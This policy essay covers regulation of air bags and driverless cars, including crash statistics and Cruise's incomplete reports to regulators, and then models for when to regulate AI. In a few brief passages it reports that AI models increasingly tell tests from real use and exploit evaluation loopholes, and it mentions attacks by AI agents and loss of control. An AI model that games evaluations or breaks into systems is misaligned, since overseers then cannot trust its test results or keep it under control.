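An air bag has to inflate in about a twentieth of a second. Early ones could burst out at 200 miles an hour or more, partly because NHTSA's crash test required them to stop an unbelted dummy. Most adults sat far enough back to be safe, but that speed was extremely dangerous for a baby in a rear-facing seat, whose head was right beside the air bag, and for an unbelted child thrown forward by braking. In head-on crashes, early air bags made a baby in a rear-facing seat about five and a half times as likely to die.

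By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 29 babies in rear-facing seats and 162 other children, in crashes at fairly low speeds. Kahane estimates that air bags had saved a net 42,856 lives by 2012, after subtracting the children killed. But most of the people saved were adults, so the benefit went largely to a different group from the children who died.

These deaths resulted at least partly from the design of the test, which measured how well an air bag protected an adult and did not check what it would do to a child. NHTSA already knew of the danger and had delayed the rule in earlier years partly because of the risk to children. Wide use did reveal how serious the problem was, but the deaths don't prove that regulators need long experience with a technology before requiring it.

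NHTSA relaxed the test in March 1997 so that carmakers could install gentler air bags. These reduced deaths among babies and children by 83 percent in crashes at low and moderate speeds, and protected belted drivers as well as the original air bags had. From September 2003, NHTSA phased in a requirement that air bags also stay off or inflate gently when a small child is in the seat. Both improvements went only into new cars. From 1998, people who had to carry a child in front could pay for a switch to turn off an older car's air bag, but in 2012 about 17 percent of cars on American roads still had the original type of air bag.

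## How regulators handled automated vehicles before and after they reached the road

American regulators did nearly the opposite of what the seat-belt comparison suggests. In 2026 an ordinary new car had to meet dozens of federal safety standards, but no federal standard tested how well an automated driving system drives. Such a system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. The driverless taxis in American cities are Level 4, which means they drive themselves only in certain places and conditions, where nobody has to be ready to take over.

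### Standards that assume a driver

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet its standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a dangerous defect. The standards do not prohibit a company from putting a computer in charge of a car with the usual controls, as Waymo did. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis.

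Existing safety standards become a problem when a company leaves out the controls for a human driver. The brake standard calls for a "foot control", and the mirror standard describes what the driver must be able to see. In February 2016 NHTSA's lawyers told Google that they would count the computer as the driver of its planned car, which had no steering wheel or pedals. This helped with rules about giving the driver information, since the car could send it to the computer. But the car still could not meet the brake standard, because that standard required a control worked by foot.

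A manufacturer can ask for an exemption, but the law generally limits each one to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle, a small delivery robot with no seats. The exemption allowed Nuro to leave off the mirrors, since the robot has no driver to use them.

### Voluntary guidance and two failed bills

NHTSA's first broad policy on automated vehicles, issued in September 2016, was guidance that companies could legally ignore. NHTSA asked developers to describe how they handled 15 matters, such as cybersecurity and what the car does after a crash, and raised the idea of asking Congress for the power to approve such vehicles before sale. A year later, under a new president, NHTSA issued new guidance, also voluntary, that cut the list to 12 and dropped the idea of seeking approval power.

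Congress came close to replacing the guidance with a statute. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both would have required manufacturers to report to NHTSA on how they had made their vehicles safe. Both would also have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, and let each manufacturer put far more exempt vehicles on the road:

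| Year after enactment | Existing limit | SELF DRIVE | AV START |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,500 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Second | 2,500 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Third | 2,500 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

The Senate never voted on either bill. The sponsors hoped to pass AV START by unanimous consent, but several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein, refused. They objected that states would lose their powers before any federal standard for automated driving existed, and that companies could use arbitration clauses to keep injured people out of court. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and the employee who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone. The sponsors failed to attach AV START to other legislation that December, and both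 bills lapsed in January 2019.

Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers did fight the 2017 bills over arbitration. But the senators also objected that the bills would have removed state rules immediately and left NHTSA to write federal ones later, and that objection was serious regardless of who raised it.

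### Crash reports and the end of Cruise

In June 2021, NHTSA took the first binding federal step aimed at automated driving by ordering companies to report crashes. The order covers crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems in consumer cars, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Unlike the seat belt standards, it applied to vehicles already on the road, because it required information rather than equipment.

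At first, companies operating driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers found 977 separate incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a human was driving, 736 remained. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of these, or 22 percent, to the police.

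NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, adding a property-damage threshold for reporting crashes, similar to those in police-reporting rules. This leaves researchers with far fewer reports to read, but a series of harmless scrapes can reveal a fault before it causes an injury. The new form also left out the postcode of the crash, according to Waymo, until NHTSA restored it that September.

Companies still do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Without mileage figures, crash counts are easy to misread. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and classes the trend as increasing. But Waymo, which files about two-thirds of the reports, drove roughly 40 million driverless miles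 in 2024 and about 120 million in 2025. Crashes per mile therefore probably fell, although the change in reporting rules halfway through 2025 makes it hard to say by how much.

The reporting order mattered most in the case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. It recalled 950 cars to fix the software, and its chief executive resigned.

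In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. That December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis. The fines were trivial next to that sum. California did far more damage by taking away Cruise's permit. If either of the 2017 bills had passed, the state might not have been able to do this, because they would have barred states from regulating the performance of automated vehicles.

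### Rewriting the standards

While it collected crash reports, NHTSA began to revise safety standards that assumed a human driver. A rule issued in March 2022, in force since that September, kept the level of occupant protection but adapted the requirements to cars without manual controls. These cars have no driver's seat, so the rule treats the left front seat as a passenger seat and applies the same air-bag requirements for protecting children as on the right. The rule exempts vehicles that carry only cargo from the occupant-protection requirements.

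In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would submit to independent assessment and share data in return for easier exemptions. The administration changed five days later, and the new one focused on removing obstacles to automated vehicles. That year it extended an exemption for demonstrations and research, which had covered only imports, to American-built vehicles. It gave the first of these exemptions to Zoox, an Amazon company whose taxi has no steering wheel. In September it announced plans to revise the standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights.

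Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that in June 2026 the government also proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the performance requirements would stay and only the "design-restricting elements" would go. A car would still have to stop as well as before, but it would not need a pedal if its passengers had no part in driving it. Morrison wants to do the same for mirrors.

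On 23 October NHTSA proposed changes to the lighting standard, including specifications for cyan lamps on automated vehicles. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) suspects that the changes were written for Tesla's Cybercab, arguing that only Tesla has a car without a steering wheel. Tesla would benefit from the changes, but so would Zoox.

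The best-known of the 2026 ideas is to end a steering wheel requirement that does not exist. On 9 July Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported that NHTSA would "absolutely" consider ending it for driverless cars. A week later Morrison said that federal standards do not require steering wheels and only refer to them indirectly. NHTSA may have to edit those references, but as of July there had only been an interview and no formal proposal.

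None of these changes would test how the cars drive. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule that would, by setting "behavioral competencies" (things an automated system must be able to do) and objective, repeatable tests for each. NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess them. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than twelve years after the first guidance.

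Morrison wants manufacturers to know for certain whether a vehicle passes. This certainty is fair to manufacturers, but it favours tests they can prepare for, and early air bags passed their tests yet killed people the tests did not cover. The incidents behind the planned rule would have been hard to list in advance. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Driverless cars have also got in the way of ambulances and fire engines. A regulator in 2016 might have foreseen the problem with school buses, but probably not that a driverless car could be stuck at a fire with nobody there able to move it.

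### Approval before use in Britain and Europe

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can legally drive itself only if the government has authorised it, and safe driving is a condition of authorisation. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution.

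A careful and competent driver is a more demanding standard than an average one because, as Teoh and colleagues note, average crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The higher standard is also harder to check. In simulations, Waymo compares its software to a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard, but it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. British officials will therefore have to rely partly on tests and judgement.

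Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, when no driverless taxi service was open to the British public. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, the government brought small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses forward to spring 2026. This let officials watch some vehicles in service before completing the detailed rules.

Most of Europe follows United Nations vehicle regulations, under which a national authority approves each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. The first UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020, covered only lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Under the regulation, when another car cuts in, the automated system should avoid any crash that a competent driver could have avoided. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the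 danger and another 0.75 to begin braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres.

The European Union went further in 2022, with rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including driverless shuttles and taxis, but it allowed only 1,500 of each type a year. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, which its parent body was due to vote on that June. The draft relies on audits of how a company manages safety, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. NHTSA had asked for much of this in 2016, but compliance was voluntary.

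In July 2026, the same week that Morrison talked about steering wheels, the EU began to require ordinary cars to have a camera that watches the driver's face for distraction, according to Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*. The American and European policies mostly apply to different vehicles, so a government could sensibly adopt both, although Popa presents them as opposite bets.

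### Why test driving cannot prove a car safe

A regulator might try to avoid these difficulties by making companies test their cars until the results showed they were safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long that would take.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, a rate *r* of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance that they would drive *n* miles without a death would be about *e*^(−*rn*). Showing with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers would require enough miles without a death for this chance to fall to 5 percent. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, which is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5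 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing that driverless cars are better takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock assumed cars that really were 20 percent safer and asked how far they must drive for a test to have a good chance of detecting it:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show cars are no worse | Miles to show cars are 20% better |
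|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can estimate injury rates from far fewer miles of driving, and years earlier. Inferring death rates from injury rates is risky, because a system could avoid many minor collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake.

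The European rules of 2022 suggest an even stricter target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles. Demonstrating this through driving alone would take about 750 million miles without a death, so European authorities have to use audits, simulations and track tests. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that companies could not prove safety before release by driving alone, and that regulators needed other methods and adaptable rules. Statistical proof about deaths can only come from driverless cars already on the road, so regulators could not get it before allowing them there.

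Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the figure in the first row. Those miles do not meet the RAND test. In January 2025, a speeding human driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The RAND rate also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers city streets, and Waymo changed its software many times during those miles. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

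### What the crash records show

There is now good evidence about injuries and ordinary crashes for one company, Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with human rates, which the researchers took from police reports and mileage data for the places where Waymo operates. According to Waymo, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent rarer than the human benchmark, crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82 percent rarer, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent rarer. All the researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that anyone can download.

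IIHS has no stake in Waymo, which makes the study by Teoh and colleagues a useful check, although it is still a preprint. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, left out freeways, and compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
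|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's cars were 81 percent less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that caused an injury, and 91 percent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, far too few to draw a conclusion from. There were no deaths, but human drivers in these areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so the absence of deaths over 50 million miles is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes.

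Waymo's more recent figures, through June 2026, show a similar reduction in injury crashes, 82 percent. They also show 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

Although Waymo and IIHS agree, their estimates of how often human drivers crash differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time. IIHS makes no such allowance and includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's choices are reasonable for taxis that work in the city centre, but they make the company look better. Even on the IIHS figures, Waymo had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than human drivers.

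Some of the reduction comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at how severe crashes were once they had happened. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of comparable crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. They cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes or injures fewer pedestrians.

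These results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in early driverless service in San Francisco, counting even very minor contacts. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its commercial service. Those rates are based on only 14 Waymo crashes and about 44 Cruise crashes, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Researchers can easily miss this difference between the companies in the federal data. Jang found that Waymo reports the operator of a driverless car as "none", whereas Cruise reported a remote operator. A search for crashes with no operator from 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash.

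### The cost of waiting and the 2017 bills

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, by Kalra and David Groves, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for near-perfect driverless cars. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or how quickly people would adopt them, so they ran their model under 500 sets of assumptions. Over about 15 years, allowing the cars early saved more lives in nearly every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over about 30 years, it saved more lives in every case, sometimes more than half a million.

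Suppose, for example, that human drivers kill 37,000 people a year and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 370 people a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would save 3,330. If the safer cars take ten years to develop, releasing the 10 percent safer cars now would save 3,700 people in the meantime. It may also bring the better cars sooner, because companies learn from experience on the road.

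But suppose a crash in an early car causes a scandal that keeps all driverless cars off the road for two years after the better ones would have been ready. The delay would lead to 6,660 additional deaths, more than the early release prevented. Cruise shows that this could happen, although its collapse did not stop Waymo from expanding. The RAND result is a good argument against demanding near perfection. It gives less support to releasing cars whose safety nobody has established, because it assumes that the early cars are already safer than human drivers.

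The claim that the 2017 bills would have saved many lives, from which Frazier and Thierer draw a lesson for AI, needs cars that were ready. Hardly any were. Waymo's driverless mileage, as Teoh and colleagues report it, was tiny until 2023:

| Year | Waymo's driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 74,000 |
| 2021 | 328,000 |
| 2022 | 524,000 |
| 2023 | 9.1 million |
| 2024 | 40.0 million |

The 2021 figure leaves out the months before crash reporting began, and possibly more, but a fuller count would barely change Waymo's total of about 50 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.5 deaths would be expected over that distance. Cars with an 80 percent lower death rate would have needed to drive about 320 billion miles, more than 6,000 times Waymo's total, to prevent even 1 percent of the 278,000 road deaths that Frazier and Thierer cite for 2018 to 2024.

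The bills would not have removed the main obstacle either. They would have raised the limits only for vehicles that needed an exemption, and Waymo's taxis needed none because they had steering wheels and pedals. Waymo's main constraint was making its cars drive safely in one city after another. A manufacturer that used the House bill's limits in full could have built 275,000 vehicles in four years. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have covered 13.75 billion miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would kill about 150 people. Preventing most of those deaths every year would be well worth doing, but no company had software fit for a fleet of that size.

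The bills might have helped over a longer period. A national framework could have attracted investment, and General Motors blamed regulatory uncertainty in 2024 when it gave up the Origin, a Cruise taxi designed without a steering wheel. If a 2017 law had brought Waymo's present service forward by two years, most of the benefit would come after 2024, as the fleet grows. But Cruise, whose cars had a worse record than Waymo's, was probably the company best placed to use the exemptions, because it planned to build the Origin in large numbers.

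## How to decide when to write a safety rule

Governments often learn what is wrong with a technology at about the time it becomes slow and expensive to change. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

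Cars fit this description well. A city in 1900 could easily have limited them, but nobody knew that their exhaust would cause smog. Scientists worked that out in the 1950s, when millions of people already lived in places they could leave only by car.

### Knowledge and control

Taken literally, the dilemma means that governments can never control a technology's risks. The legal scholar Edward Parson disagrees in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He thinks that to control a risk, governments need both knowledge of how the harm occurs and the power to prevent it, and that they have often had enough of both since 1980.

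Regulators can understand a new technology's risks early if it does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory may release an old pollutant, whose effects they can predict without understanding the factory. When regulators know less about the risks, strong control can make up for it. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, skilled organisations run them, and almost everyone accepts strict precautions. Research is also fairly easy to control, because governments fund much of it. For example, scientists paused some early genetic engineering experiments while they assessed the danger.

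Parson finds that governments have struggled most with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as refrigerants' damage to the ozone layer, and with technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. He also warns about broad labels such as "artificial intelligence", which can cover activities with very different risks. A law aimed at such a label may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

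The dilemma is worse for some AI risks than for others. Governments know roughly what they want to prevent when the harm is familiar, as when hiring software rejects qualified women or an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers as human hackers do. They know much less about how people might lose control of a system far more capable than themselves.

It is also hard to tell at the time whether a technology is still in its early stage. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying it was "much too early to think about regulation". They replied that AI already affected billions of people through search engines and phones, and that policy can matter most while a technology is young. They were right about the systems people were already using, though Hassabis may have been right about those his company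 hoped to build.

### Rules or lawsuits

A government that doesn't know what to require can leave the matter to the courts. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and regulation has it when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause or when victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth is the administrative cost of each system.

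*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the first three mathematically. A company spends *x* on safety, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of safety plus the expected harm. But the company pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), and spends too little if *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. A regulator can require more spending but doesn't know each company's *h*, so it has to set one standard for all companies, based on the average *h*.

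As an illustration, suppose that a company spending *x* thousand dollars has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of an accident. An accident at one company would do $100,000 of harm, and an accident at the other would do $4.9 million. Both can afford to pay, but victims sue only 36 percent of the time. The results, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Policy | Low-risk company spends | High-risk company spends | Total spending and expected harm |
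|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 69 | 158 |
| Liability alone | 5 | 41 | 179 |
| Regulation alone | 49 | 49 | 198 |
| Both | 9 | 41 | 177 |

Regulation alone makes the low-risk company spend far too much. With both regulation and liability, the regulator can lower the standard from 49 to 9, because fear of lawsuits makes the high-risk company spend 41 anyway. The gain over liability alone is small here, but it depends on how often victims sue. If they sued only 4 percent of the time, liability alone would cost 414, and the best policy would be to require both companies to spend 49.

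Hiring software is probably closer to the 4 percent case, since rejected applicants rarely know that a program treated them unfairly. A catastrophe raises the other problem, because the harm could far exceed any company's assets. Liability is more promising for an ordinary chatbot error that costs an identifiable customer money. With liability, legislators also don't have to foresee as much, which is useful when a technology is new, but it prevents harm only if the company can foresee it.

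### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be valuable when it brings information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions that cannot be undone, such as clearing a forest. Suppose clearing it would bring in 50 this decade and 50 the next, for a total of 100. If left standing, the forest is worth 10 this decade. There is a 30 percent chance that biologists will find a useful medicine in it, which would make it worth 200 next decade. Otherwise it will be worth nothing that decade. Preserving it forever is worth 10 + 0.3 × 200, or 70 on average, so clearing it looks better.

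But the owner can also wait a decade, see what the biologists find, and clear the forest only if they find nothing. That is worth 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50, or 105. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty remains afterwards.

This argument favours postponing whichever step is harder to reverse. Legislators can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument therefore supports delaying the model's release more than delaying the rule, although people in the AI debate who want to wait usually mean delaying the rule. Laws can also do lasting damage. They can drive companies out of business, and Britain took until 1896 to free light cars from a speed limit meant for traction engines. The OECD describes a similar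 conflict over global warming, where spending on prevention may be unrecoverable and the warming may be irreversible.

The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead from information that only the project can provide. Biologists can study a forest without clearing it, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. When only the project can provide the information, the case for going ahead on some scale is stronger. Similarly, researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI model can write malicious code, but they may not learn how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers until some of them use it.

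*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In its model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows.

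Their illustrative calculation assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. They also assume that half the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and that the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. Surprisingly, it should take almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because society loses relatively little by waiting for benefits that keep growing quickly.

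Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. They think their results support the European Union's approach of stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI.

Nobody knows the right values for AI, so the 40 years is not a forecast. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people could learn more from early use, which might justify trying the technology in a few industries. In the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans similarly recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them. The model covers only adoption, so it is little help in understanding accidents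 during development, such as the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can show what people who disagree about timing are disagreeing about. The numbers below are an illustration, not estimates for AI.

Suppose a safety rule would cost *C* = 10, including any useful products it delays. The technology is dangerous with probability *p* = 0.1, in which case it will do *D* = 500 of damage unless a rule stops it. A government that waits will find out whether the danger is real and write a rule only if it is. By the time that rule takes effect, a share *L* of the damage has already happened. A government that acts now pays for the rule whether or not the danger is real, and the rule prevents a share *s* of that early damage. For simplicity, suppose later damage is zero under either policy, because the government can correct a poor early rule at no extra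 cost once it understands the danger.

Waiting costs *pC* + *pLD* on average. Acting now costs *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*LD*. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*C*(1 − *p*) > *p* × *s* × *L* × *D*

The left side is the average saving from not writing an unnecessary rule, and the right side is the average early damage that the rule would have prevented.

| Case | Saving from waiting | Early damage a rule would prevent | Cheaper policy |
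|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds slowly, good rule (*L* = 0.1, *s* = 1) | 9 | 5 | Wait |
| Harm builds quickly, good rule (*L* = 0.5, *s* = 1) | 9 | 25 | Act |
| Harm builds quickly, poor rule (*L* = 0.5, *s* = 0.3) | 9 | 7.5 | Wait |

The probability of danger is the same in all three cases. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a disaster is and still disagree about when to regulate, because one expects slower harm or a worse rule. In the second case, acting now is better as long as the probability is above about 4 percent, so a person who puts it at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should support the same rule despite disagreeing about the danger.

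Dario Amodei's objection that detailed rules in 2023 would have missed the real risks implies a low *s*. Yann LeCun's jet-airliner comparison also implies a low *s*, and his expectation of gradual progress implies a low *L*.

The seat-belt comparison assumes that the danger is certain, as it was for car crashes in the 1960s and is for AI harms that people have already documented. If *p* is 1, the left side of the inequality is zero, and waiting saves nothing. Uncertainty about whether the harm exists is then no reason to wait, though a rule might still not be worth having if it costs more than the damage it prevents.

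For future AI, nobody can measure *p* or *D*, and if *D* includes human extinction, even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The example also assumes that a government can easily correct a bad rule. James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, warns in *Rules for Robots* about "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials adopt a solution before they understand the problem. If such a rule is hard to remove, acting early has a bigger downside than the formula suggests.

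AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, which draws on more than 100 experts, doesn't recommend any policy.

### Between acting and waiting

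Governments have options between writing a full rule now and doing nothing. The cheapest is usually to require companies to report what they know. Suppose in the worked example that a reporting requirement costs 1 and helps the government respond when a fifth of the damage has happened instead of half. The average cost is then 12, compared with 26 for waiting without reports and 27.5 for a poor early rule. Only a good early rule costs less, at 10, and the government may not know how to write one.

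Reporting works best when small accidents come before large ones. NHTSA's crash reports could reveal a fault in driverless cars because a fleet has many minor collisions for every death. They would be much less useful for a danger whose first sign was a catastrophe.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, also puts information first. It takes a "trust but verify" approach, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), and recommends transparency, reporting of harmful incidents, and thresholds that regulators can adjust.

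Another option is to write the rule now but apply it only if a test finds a danger, which is often called an if-then commitment. For example, a law might require a developer to add specified safeguards before releasing a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Several companies did something similar voluntarily in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The companies added safeguards because they could not show that the models were safe, which is a stricter standard than waiting for proof of danger.

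The value of a trigger depends on how accurate its test is. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous technologies and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. In the worked example with *L* = 0.5 and a rule that works fully when triggered, the average cost is 6.9 plus the cost of testing. This is better than the average cost of 10 for a good early rule that applies to everyone, because the triggered rule doesn't apply to most safe technologies. But if the test catches only 30 percent of dangerous technologies, the cost rises to 19.4, and the universal rule is much better.

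AI tests may be getting worse at detecting dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A trigger also does little good if a company can change it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary.

Expiry dates and scheduled reviews address the risk of entrenching a bad rule. With an expiry date, the rule ends unless legislators renew it, so supporters have to show that it is still worth having. But a good rule can lapse because legislators are busy or divided. A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while someone examines it, but legislators can ignore the results. An expiry date therefore suits a burdensome rule based on weak evidence, and a review suits a rule that would be dangerous to remove suddenly.

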